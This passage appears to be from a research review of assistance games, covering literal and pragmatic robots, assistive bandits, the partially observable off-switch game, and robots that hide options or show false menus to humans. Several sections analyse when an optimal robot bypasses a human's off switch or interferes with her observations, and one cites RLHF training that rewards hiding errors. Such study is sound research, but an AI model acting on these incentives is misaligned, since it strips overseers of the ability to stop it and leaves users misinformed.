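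If the human puts her block at the side, the pragmatic robot takes this as a request for A, and if she puts it on top, as a request for B. The robot puts its own block at the side in both cases, so her block decides which figure they build. A literal human who wants B puts her block at the side half the time and gets A instead. She could have built B by putting her block on top, and she can do that if she plays again. With a literal robot, a human who wants A cannot solve the problem by changing where she puts her block.

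Which robot is better on average depends on what share of people teach. In this example, the literal robot earns 1.6 with everyone, while the pragmatic robot earns 2.0 with teachers and 1.2 with others, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than half of people teach. This threshold rises to 78% if the robot's initial probability for A is 0.1 and falls to 14% if that probability is 0.3. If the probability is one third or higher, the literal robot also responds to a side placement with a side placement, and the two robots behave identically.

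### When one action settles the goal

If the robot is perfectly literal, a teacher in this game has no reason to prefer one placement over the other. Both earn 0 if she wants A and 2 if she wants B, so the convention that side means A must come from somewhere else.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive it by supposing that the woman expects a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it follows the Boltzmann formula with a noise level of 1. If she wants A, a side placement is then worth 0.68 to her and a top placement −0.24. If she wants B, a side placement is worth 1.32 and a top placement 1.76. A rational woman now chooses the side for A and the top for B. The pragmatic robot can repeat this reasoning to infer from her placement whether she wants A or B.

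They call a game "action-separable" if it meets two conditions:

- Every goal has at least one best signal, and no action is a best signal for two different goals.
- Signaling is free. After any of these signals, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Their theorem states that in such a game, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot form an optimal pair. The human's signal makes the robot certain of the goal, and sending it does not lower the payoff. The pair therefore does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start, which is the best any pair can do. Their shortcut is fast because it needs no further rounds of reasoning about each other.

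Many tasks do not meet these conditions. In the soup-and-salad example from the first section, a woman with a slight preference for salad gave up 0.02 in reward to signal it by making one portion of each. The colored grid has eight possible reward functions but only four moves, so no single move could identify the right function. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work games in which one action must serve for several goals.

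The theorem also holds only in the limit as both players' noise levels approach zero. If their method is applied to the block game with the woman's noise level set to 0.2, a side placement raises the pragmatic robot's probability for A from 20% to 71%, and it completes A. If her noise level is 1, the probability rises only to 31%, and the robot builds B, as a literal robot would. The robot switches from A to B at a noise level of about 0.37.

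The threshold also depends on how error-prone she expects the robot to be. If she expects a literal robot with a noise level of 0.2 instead of 1, the two placements differ in value by only about 0.07 points, and her own noise level must be below about 0.05 for the signal to work. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that when the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, this difference shrinks exponentially as the robot she imagines becomes more reliable. Their results are calculations for simulated players, so they do not show whether people would find or follow the convention.

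### Steering the robot is not stopping it

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the pragmatic robot "corrigible", meaning that the woman can steer it to any goal it considers possible, whatever it believed at the start. They do not mean that it accepts shutdown. The block game has no off switch, and the robot has no way to bypass her, so the theorem provides no evidence about whether the robot would defer to her.

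The pragmatic robot is easy to steer because one action makes it certain of the goal, but that certainty can also make it hard to stop. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain its plan is good defers only to a perfectly rational human. Suppose a literal woman wants B, puts her block at the side and then sees the robot reach for another side placement. If she had an off switch and the robot thought there was even a small chance she would press it by mistake, it would have reason to ignore her. The literal robot would have more reason to let her intervene, because it would still give A a probability of one third.

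### Telling teachers from everyone else

A robot that could recognize whether someone is teaching would not have to interpret everyone's behavior the same way. Ho and colleagues tested a simulated observer that was unsure whether each demonstrator was trying to inform it. After observing the paths on the colored grid, it assigned a higher probability to teaching when the demonstrator had in fact been showing the task. The difference was small but statistically clear, so the behavior contains some evidence about who is teaching. However, Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot gained nothing from a model that allowed for both teaching and non-teaching behavior.

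*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can adapt to individual speakers. The model builds structures from colored blocks, following instructions from two simulated speakers who sometimes leave out a color or a number. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when the context supplies it, so "stack two blocks" after a blue tower means two blue blocks. Literal Lisa leaves details out without meaning anything by it, and the obvious guess is wrong for 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model learns which structure the speaker wanted.

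GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all used context to fill gaps in the instructions without being told to. When asked to rate their confidence on a four-point scale, all three were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, by 0.6, 0.28 and 0.1 points respectively. They remained confident about complete instructions from either speaker.

In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question deducted 5. Under this scoring, asking is worthwhile if the obvious guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. A builder that understood both speakers would therefore ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and Pia about none.

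| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had distinguished the speakers best, almost never asked questions, and the other two questioned both speakers nearly equally. Of the human participants who could type questions but received no answers, half asked at least one, and they asked more often with Lisa (37.1% of trials) than with Pia (27.5%). The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the experiment shows that a robot serving both kinds of people has to change its behavior after noticing which kind it is dealing with, and that this is a separate difficulty from noticing.

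### The verdict on each pairing

The table gives the verdict on joint optimality for each pairing.

| Human | Robot | Joint optimality | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | Preserved under a condition | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proof needs a free signal for every goal and a human who almost never errs. With real teachers, the pragmatic robot had no measurable advantage in Milli and Dragan's test. |
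| Pedagogic | Literal | Weakened | The robot misses part of the signal and earns 1.6 instead of 2.0 in the block game. With real teachers, it did at least as well as the pragmatic robot in Milli and Dragan's test. |
| Literal | Literal | Preserved | The robot's model is correct, so its response is the best one on average. Some goals may still be out of her reach. |
| Literal | Pragmatic | Weakened | The robot treats accidents as signals and earns 1.2 instead of 1.6. It was also the least accurate pairing in Milli and Dragan's test with real people. |

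If a designer knows nothing about the users, the ranking favors the literal robot, because its worst pairing is never worse than the pragmatic robot's worst. Evidence from real people's demonstrations is mixed. Milli and Dragan found no advantage for the pragmatic robot, but Ho and colleagues found that human observers were slightly more accurate when they expected the demonstrator to be teaching. The case for the pragmatic robot is strongest when each goal in the task has its own clear signal, users know the signals, and the robot's initial belief might be badly wrong.

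None of this work tested deference or open information. In all these games, the human and the robot share a payoff by assumption, and the colored-grid experiment reproduced this by adding the learner's points to the teacher's bonus.

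## People who are still learning

The humans in the earlier sections know what they want, even when they choose badly or do not teach. But people often find out what they like by trying it. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan calls it "very weird" that assistance games leave this out, since it is hard to know whether you like durian before you taste it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still discovering her preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues still assumed that the human knows her goal, but dropped the assumption that she and the robot agree on a joint plan in advance.

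### Helping someone who has to taste

A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem whose name comes from slot machines. A player repeatedly picks one of several options without knowing their average payoffs, and has to balance trying new options against repeating the best one so far. In the assistive version, an evening in the kitchen has three steps:

1. The woman asks for a dish, going by what she has eaten so far and how much she enjoyed it.
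2. The robot serves that dish or a different one. It remembers her requests and what it served, but it never sees how much she enjoyed anything.
3. She eats the dish and finds out how much she likes it.

Her enjoyment is the payoff for both of them. Their regret is the enjoyment they lose compared with serving her favorite every evening.

If the human already knows her favorite and asks for it more often than for anything else, the robot can serve her most frequent request, like the learning robot in the earlier soup-and-salad example. Chan and colleagues proved that its expected regret then stays finite however long the game lasts. If she is still learning what she likes, the same robot can fail permanently. Suppose she knows she enjoys soup on 60% of evenings and would enjoy curry on 80%, but has never had curry. She tries it on the first evening and has a one-in-five chance of disliking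 it. If she does, she asks for soup from then on, the robot serves it, and she never gets the evidence that would change her mind. Without the robot, she might have corrected the mistake by asking for curry again on a whim. But once soup is ahead in the count, the robot treats such a request as a slip and serves soup anyway.

Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can still help a person who is learning which dish she likes, if she asks for the dish with the best average so far more often than any other. On a few evenings, which become rarer over time, the robot serves each dish in turn, whatever she asks for. On the other evenings it serves the dish she has requested most often. She eventually tastes every dish often enough to know her favorite, and the average loss per evening shrinks to zero.

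### Better alone, harder to help

One might expect a person who learns well alone to be the easiest to help, but this is not always so. Suppose there are two dishes. The woman enjoys one on 80% of evenings and the other on 40%, and at first neither she nor the robot knows which is which. She might follow either of two rules:

- Repeat or switch: she asks for the same dish again if she enjoyed it, and for the other one if she didn't. Researchers call this "win-stay-lose-shift".
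- Fixed trial: she alternates between the dishes for six evenings, then always asks for the one she enjoyed more often, tossing a coin if they tie.

| Her rule | Dinners enjoyed alone, long run | Dinners enjoyed with the best robot, long run |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or switch | 70% | 80% |
| Fixed trial | 74% | 74% |

A woman who repeats a dish when she enjoys it and switches when she doesn't does worse alone, because she abandons the better dish after every disappointing dinner. But the robot can always tell from her next request whether she enjoyed the last dinner, so it can learn as if it saw her enjoyment directly. In the long run, it serves the better dish almost every evening.

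The fixed trial reveals very little. Her first six requests would be the same whatever she tasted, so they contain no information about her enjoyment. The seventh reveals only which dish won, and the rest repeat it. The winner is the better dish 84% of the time. If the trial misled her, the robot has no way to find out. (The table assumes that it serves both dishes as she orders them during the trial.)

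Chan and colleagues proved that when each dinner is either enjoyable or not, a robot helping someone who repeats or switches can match the best possible player who sees every reward. They also proved a lower limit on the information any robot needs. If there are N equally likely favorites and the robot serves the wrong dish with probability at most f, her requests must carry at least (1 − f)·log₂N − 1 bits about which dish is her favorite. With 16 dishes and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 2.6 bits, compared with the 4 bits needed to identify the favorite with certainty. The robot must also make sure she tastes the dishes, because she cannot convey what she has not yet learned.

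When a person is still learning which dishes she likes, inferring how much she likes each one is harder than inferring which she likes best. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, proved that no method of estimating an option's value from choices alone can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tried it. Someone who quickly gives up on bad dishes therefore reveals little about how bad they are. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what she currently believes about the options instead of their true values. This works while she varies her choices. Once she settles on one dish, many beliefs would produce the same behavior, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

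### When the robot assumes she already knows

Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated humans choose among four options over 50 rounds, with a payoff of 1 or 0 each time. The table shows how much the robot added to the total payoff.

| How the human chooses | Robot knows her rule | Robot assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
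| Repeat or switch | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might still prove good, with random errors (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal rule for someone alone (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, the human who repeats or switches had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best human without help. The robot made the nearly optimal human slightly worse off, but only because its training was imperfect, since it could have done as well as she did alone by copying her choices. Across the rules Chan and colleagues tested, pairs had lower regret when the human's first five choices carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

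When the robot assumed that a learner already knew her tastes, four of the five humans ended up worse off than with no robot. For three of the five rules, the robot's estimate of the payoffs was also worse after it had watched five choices than before it had watched any.

Assuming the wrong kind of learner can also be harmful. A robot trained for the nearly optimal human reduced the payoff of every other learner except the one who follows the upper credible limit. A robot trained for the human in the first row helped all four less skilled learners, so a rough model may sometimes be enough. Designers can also estimate the learning rule from data, as Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) do in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*.

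All of these humans were simulated. In a later review of the paper, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks it is important to model learning, but worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting and wishes it had used human data.

*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion study with human participants, which varied the machine's skill rather than the human's. In it, 52 people played six slot machines for 30 rounds with suggestions from various programs. Two of the programs had nearly the same regret alone, 22 and 23 points, but people paired with the first had 6 points less regret than people paired with the second. A third program had a regret of 36 alone, yet people did about as well with it as with the one with a regret of 23. Participants named their choice before seeing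 the suggestion and switched to the program's choice only about 4% of the time. The suggestions seem to have worked mainly by influencing later choices. A robot that plans as if people will follow its advice would therefore misjudge how much it helps.

### Learning a joint plan without agreeing on one

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which the human knows what she wants each evening, though her wants may change from one evening to the next. She acts first and the robot responds. The robot sees the reward, unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, but it doesn't learn what its other responses would have earned.

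A joint policy is again a pair of rules, one for her and one for the robot. Over T rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret as

α × (total reward of the best fixed joint policy in hindsight) − (total reward the pair actually earned),

where α is the share of the best result that the pair is trying to reach. They set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and proved that regret then grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks toward zero, though slowly: halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The result concerns the long run and gives no figure for the first few hundred dinners.

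The 63% comes from the difficulty of finding a good joint policy. Suppose the woman can lay a red or a blue card on the counter, and the robot's plan assigns one dish to each card. She has six equally likely moods. Soup suits moods 1 to 3, salad suits moods 4 to 6, and stew suits moods 2 to 5. Under any plan, she will lay down a card that gets her a dish she wants, if either card does, so the problem is to choose two dishes that suit as many moods as possible.

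Adding salad to an empty plan satisfies three moods, but adding it to a plan that already includes stew satisfies only one more. This pattern of diminishing returns is called submodularity. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that their assistance games always have it, because the more signal-response pairs a plan contains, the more likely it is to include one as good as the next pair added.

A planner that starts with the most popular dish picks stew and satisfies only five moods, while soup and salad would satisfy all six. With two cards it could check every plan, but with ten cards and 20 dishes there are about ten trillion. Efficient approximate methods exist for submodular problems. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adapted one that finds a blended plan, in which a card might mean 70% soup and 30% salad, and then uses a random draw to pick a definite plan. On average, the definite plan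 keeps at least 63% of the blended plan's value.

No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. That would mean randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists do not believe. The proof takes a problem known to be hard, choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible, and turns it into a game like the one with the cards. This limit applies to the hardest games, so a pair may well do better in an ordinary kitchen.

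### What the human still has to do

The two players do not need to agree on a plan, but the woman has to follow a demanding procedure. She runs the planning algorithm on a record of what she wanted on past evenings. The algorithm gives her both halves of a joint policy, and she follows hers as if the robot already knew its half. The robot tries different responses to each of her actions and learns from the rewards which ones work. The algorithm rarely changes the plan, so the robot has time to learn its half.

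She must therefore know her goal each evening and what every combination of actions would be worth to her. She must also stick to the plan while the robot is still responding badly. The robot needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives, and it can use any standard learning method that adapts quickly enough. The theorem does not show that people would behave this way.

The guarantee also requires that her preferences not react to what happens in the game, so it doesn't cover a woman who tires of soup because the robot keeps making it. If an adversary could choose her preferences in response to past play, any pair of learners would permanently fall short of the best joint policy in some games. With three possible preferences and two signals, the loss can be at least one sixth of the maximum reward per round.

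If the human and robot agree on a code in advance, regret grows only as the square root of T, again apart from logarithmic factors. Whenever the plan changes, the human uses her actions to encode the robot's part of the new plan. With four actions each and 10,000 rounds, this takes 18 rounds per change, and her actions in those rounds may have nothing to do with what she wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the pair could learn as fast without a code.

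### Optimality, payoff and deference

In the assistive bandit, joint optimality is preserved if the robot knows how the woman learns, though how much the best robot can then achieve depends on what her requests reveal. If the robot wrongly assumes that she already knows her tastes, joint optimality is weakened, and she may be better off without the robot. Joint optimality is also weakened in the repeated game, where the general guarantee is only 63% of the best joint payoff, even if she follows the procedure exactly.

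Both papers keep the assumption of shared payoff, meaning that the human and the robot receive the same reward. As before, the human's signals need not be literally true. In the assistive bandit, she could ask for soup after every dinner she enjoyed and salad after every one she didn't, and a robot that knew this code would serve her well.

Neither paper tests deference. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite the off-switch game but do not analyze shutdown. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, the robot can override any request, and must do so to make the person try new dishes. They also tested a variant in which the robot decides each round whether to choose for her or let her choose. The robot first picked options for her to try, then let her choose until it had identified her favorite, and then made the remaining choices itself.

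The off-switch theorem's guarantee would not apply to her, because the theorem assumes that she knows what the robot's plan is worth to her. After one bad curry she would veto the next, even though she would probably enjoy it. A robot that expected first impressions to mislead her would have a reason to bypass her veto.

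## People who see less than the robot

A person who knows exactly what she wants and chooses rationally can still misjudge a robot's plan if the robot has seen something she has not. The original off-switch theorem excludes this case by assuming that the human knows everything the robot knows. Two papers from 2024 study it, one examining whether the robot still lets her switch it off and the other whether it lets her see everything it could.

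### An off-switch game with private information

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues keep the rules of the off-switch game but change what each player knows. The game starts with a randomly chosen state, which covers the facts of the situation and the human's preferences. The human and the robot each observe something about the state, possibly different things. The robot then decides whether to act at once, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. Their shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action happened. Both know the rules and the probabilities, and there is no penalty for asking her.

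In the main example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and the robot has code that works on only one of them. She knows which version she has, and the robot knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
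|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The new code crashes the old system, while the old code merely fails on the new one.

Suppose the robot always waits for the human's decision. On version 1.0, running the code is worth +3 or −5 with equal probability, so she switches the robot off and the payoff is 0. On version 2.0, it is worth −1 or +5 with equal probability, so she lets the robot proceed. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

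If the robot instead runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code, she makes the same choices as before whenever it waits. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well, so the optimal robot bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. Her veto on version 1.0 is correct given what she knows, but it would block old code that works.

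The robot in this example is unsure whether its plan is good. When it has the old code, running that code is worth +3 or −1 with equal probability. In the original game, that much doubt would make waiting strictly better.

Garber and colleagues proved that if the robot's observation reveals nothing about the state beyond what the human's reveals, the robot can always wait for her decision without lowering the best joint payoff. She does not need to know the whole state. The original theorem is a special case of this result. Conversely, if her observation adds nothing to the robot's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot never consults her.

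Communication can create either situation. If the robot can tell her which code it has, she approves exactly the two combinations that work, the average rises to 2, and the robot can always wait. If she tells the robot which system she has, the average is also 2, but the robot no longer needs to ask.

### How more information can reduce deference

A robot does not always defer more when the human learns more, or when the robot itself learns less, although these results might suggest so. Garber and colleagues found a counterexample for each case. In the first, the woman's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the robot has code of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

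| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot always waits. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the robot does best by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B. She then refuses on 1.0 and approves on the other two versions, so the pair avoids the crash worth −5 and runs the code in every other case. The average rises to 1.33. If the robot still waited with both kinds of code, the average would be only 1.17.

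The second counterexample is a robot that offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. When it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks her if there are few or some. When it cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only if there are few. With less information, it therefore consults her one third of the time instead of two thirds.

Messages can have the same effect. Allowing more messages never lowers the best joint payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones. But the robot may defer less if it can send some messages but not enough to report everything it knows. A dinner example with the same structure as the paper's proof shows why. The robot is about to pour one of three sauces over the food. It knows which one, and the woman knows which of four guests is coming. Ana is allergic to shrimp, Ben to peanuts and Cleo to both, while Dan eats anything. All twelve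 combinations of sauce and guest are equally likely, and leaving out the sauce is worth 0.

| Guest | Peanut sauce | Shrimp sauce | Plain sauce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| Ben | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| Cleo | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| Dan | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the robot can't send a signal, it always waits, and she approves only when Dan is coming. With a green light and a red light, it can use green for peanut and red for shrimp, but it then has no signal for the plain sauce. If red meant both shrimp and plain, she would often refuse a good sauce or approve a dull one. The robot does slightly better by pouring the plain sauce, which is never dangerous, without asking.

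| Signals available | Best policy for the robot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always wait | 1.25 |
| Two | Wait with peanut or shrimp, pour plain at once | 2.00 |
| Two | Always wait (second best) | 1.92 |
| Three | Always wait | 2.33 |

The two lights improve dinner and reduce the share of evenings on which the robot waits from 100% to 67%. In the paper's version, the probability of waiting can fall from 100% to almost zero when the robot gains one message. With the paper's printed payoffs, always waiting does as well as the supposed optimum, but a small change to one payoff restores the result. Garber and colleagues also constructed a game in which the robot defers less after the human loses a message.

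In all these cases, the robot's waiting changes because new information or a new message lets the pair carry out the action in a combination of states that they could not single out before. Whether the robot waits more or less often depends on what it takes to reach the best such combination.

### A human who reads nothing into the robot's waiting

So far the woman knows the robot's policy, so she can learn from the fact that it waits. In the file example, she can infer that the code is for version 2.0. Garber and colleagues also study a human who does not make such inferences and decides from her own observation alone. They cite experiments in which people who cannot coordinate in advance usually reason only one or two steps deep about each other's thinking.

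The robot still has reason to bypass such a person. In the file example, she makes the same choices as before, so the robot still runs the old code without asking. Both counterexamples about information also apply to her. Her policy and the robot's best response are quick to compute, whereas finding the best pair of policies for two fully strategic players is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

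One result does change, because telling the human more can now make both players worse off. In the next example she sees the row, the robot sees the column, and all six cases are equally likely.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell the three rows apart, she refuses in row 2, where the action is worth −0.5 on average, and approves only in row 1. The average payoff is then 0.33. If rows 1 and 2 look the same to her, she approves in both, because their combined average is +0.25. The robot can then wait in column A and switch itself off in column B, which raises the average payoff to 0.5, so a robot that could choose what she sees would have a reason to show her less.

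### Assistants that control what people see

Emmons and colleagues study robots that do have this choice. A partially observable assistance game adds to the standard game a set of possible observations for each player and a rule that gives the probability of each observation from the state and both players' actions. The robot's actions can therefore change what the human sees as well as what happens.

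As the first section explained, if the human acts optimally, a robot with no private information never needs to interfere with her observations. Suppose the robot installs software, which succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without an error log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the robot turns the log on, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. The best robot therefore turns the log on, which shows her when the installation has failed.

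In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that if these evaluators see only part of what happened, training can reward a system for making its work look better than it is, for example by hiding an error message. That system maximizes approval, whereas the robot in an assistance game maximizes the human's real payoff. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why even that robot might hide things from the human.

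### Hiding options to pass on what the robot knows

A woman asks a robot which versions of a program she can install. The robot knows which ones work with her other software, but it can't tell her and can only remove versions from the list. If three of the six versions on the list work and she picks at random, she succeeds half the time. If the robot removes the three that don't work, she always succeeds. Emmons and colleagues proved that in a game of this kind, every optimal pair of policies requires the robot to interfere with what she sees, even though she takes the list at face value.

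This seems to contradict the rule that free information never hurts someone who decides alone. The paper resolves the conflict by judging the robot's whole policy instead of each action. If the person knows that the robot removes exactly the versions that don't work, the short list tells her more than the full one would. The paper proves that some optimal pair of policies never interferes in this broader sense. This is less reassuring for someone who doesn't know the robot's policy, since she may conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

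The incentive disappears if the robot can tell her everything it has observed, because she can then have both the full list and the robot's advice. The proof assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she understands them perfectly. Emmons and colleagues expect neither assumption to hold reliably in practice, so they think the problem remains relevant for assistants that can send text.

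### Showing a false choice to learn what she prefers

The second incentive arises when the robot lacks information about the human and she chooses only for immediate reward. The paper's example is about booking computers, but the same payoffs can describe a dinner. Tonight the kitchen can make only tomato soup or onion soup, and her favorite of the two is worth 1. Tomorrow the robot must choose soup or salad for her with no idea which she prefers, and the right choice is worth 10.

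If the robot shows her the real menu, she picks her favorite soup. Her choice reveals nothing about salad, so the robot has to guess what to make tomorrow, and the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If it shows her a false menu with soup and salad, her choice reveals what to make tomorrow. Tonight she gets one of the two soups at random, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. On other evenings the choice between soup and salad is real, so she has a reason to answer truthfully even if she knows that the menu is sometimes false.

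She could make the false menu unnecessary by using a code, such as choosing tomato to mean soup and onion to mean salad. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because she and the robot would have to agree on the code, and she would have to give up her favorite soup to use it. Letting her tell the robot her preferences removes the robot's incentive to interfere, but letting the robot message her does not, because she is the one with the information it lacks. If both can send free and unlimited messages, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot never interferes and she can go on choosing for immediate reward.

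A robot with only one decision to make could just ask the person, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind a robot that makes so many decisions that asking every time would be a nuisance.

### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

The third incentive can arise even when neither side has private information. A woman must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The robot can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better setting. With the summary, she expects that setting to be worth 4.

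She is noisily rational, so she makes more mistakes when less is at stake. At τ = 1, if she reads the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7. If she reads the summary, she always sees an expected difference of 4 and errs less than 2% of the time. The table gives her average payoff.

| Noise level τ | Full manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
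| near 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 3.08 | 2.76 |

The incentive vanishes if she is perfectly rational, and in this example it reverses once her noise level exceeds about 1.3. Emmons and colleagues proved that for a single decision, if she is noisy enough, extra information never lowers her average payoff. But they also proved that for every noise level above zero, the best robot interferes in some game, since the payoffs can be scaled to match. Messages don't help here, because neither player has private information to report.

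Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by observing that people are more likely to misread a long document, but the Boltzmann formula has no term for length. In the model, the summary helps only because it hides from her that the choice sometimes hardly matters. The result depends on people really being more careless when less is at stake, and on the robot knowing by how much.

### An experiment with five products

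Emmons and colleagues simulated a game that combines private information with human error. A shopper chooses one of five products, and each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product, and the robot sees the second for some of them. The robot can hide products from her but cannot send messages. She picks from the remaining products by the Boltzmann formula, using only the numbers she sees.

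The robot's best method is to hide the products whose second number is lowest, counting each number it hasn't seen as 0.5. Hiding a product gives the shopper some of the robot's information but removes a product she might have rated highly. The simulation used 30,000 trials for each setting. The averages can also be calculated exactly in two limiting cases, when the shopper always picks the highest number she sees and when she picks at random.

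| Products hidden | Careful shopper, robot sees 0 numbers | Careful shopper, robot sees 2 | Careful shopper, robot sees 5 | Random shopper, robot sees 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

The simulation showed the same pattern. A robot with no private information should hide nothing, and the best number of products to hide grows with what the robot knows. At τ = 100, where the shopper's choice is almost random, the robot should hide four of the five products, which decides for her, even though it has seen only two numbers. With a more careful shopper, hiding too many products destroys more information than it conveys. The shopper was a program with a fixed rule, so the experiment measures the robot's incentive to hide products, not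 how people would respond to missing ones.

### Whether interference harms the human

Within the model, the robot's interference with the person's observations does not leave her worse off in expectation, because both players receive the same payoff and the robot interferes only when this raises the expected total. If she knows the robot's policy, or has accurate probabilities for the policies it might follow, her beliefs also remain calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Interference makes her less certain but not wrong on average. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for this reason, and conclude that not all interference is bad.

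The same argument applies to a robot that bypasses the off switch, since it does so only to raise a payoff it shares with the human. Garber and colleagues reply that the model's payoff function may leave out part of what a person wants. In that case, a designer may prefer a robot that defers more, even if its payoff is lower. In the file example, a robot that always waits gets an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75.

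An error in the robot's model could cause a much larger loss than that. Suppose the old code deletes the wrong files on version 2.0, which is worth −20, instead of failing harmlessly. The woman knows this, but the robot does not. If the robot always waited, she would refuse on both systems and lose nothing. If it runs the old code without asking, the average falls to −3, even if she uses her veto as well as possible when it has the new code.

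Hiding options carries a similar risk. In the product game, when a robot that sees all five numbers hides the two worst products, a careful shopper gains 0.08. If a sign error like the one in Carey's scenarios makes it hide the two best instead, she loses 0.25. Hiding products therefore helps her on average only if fewer than one robot in four has the error. She may also have no way to notice the error. A woman who cannot get the medium pot of soup can at least keep ordering it, and the robot can learn from her orders that its model is missing something. If the robot leaves the medium pot off the menu, she never orders it, and the robot gets no evidence of its mistake.

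Neth adds that a single failure to defer may cause a catastrophe if the action is irreversible. Russell's example is a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. Neth also explains why a robot might not value learning. Updating beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and a robot that assigns even a small probability to updating wrongly can have reason to refuse free information. A robot that gives special weight to the worst outcome may also refuse it, because the evidence might be misleading. Neth sees a dilemma for proofs of safety, since strong assumptions yield guarantees that may not apply to the machines people build, while weak assumptions yield few guarantees.

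Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants tell users when they withhold something and let them override that decision. They point out that chatbots already search the web and return only summaries, so users depend on a selection they did not see. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead people. Those models were trained to win approval, so the experiments do not show that a robot with a truly shared payoff would mislead people. Still, a user may be unable to tell a helpful omission from a harmful one.

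### The verdicts on deference and open information

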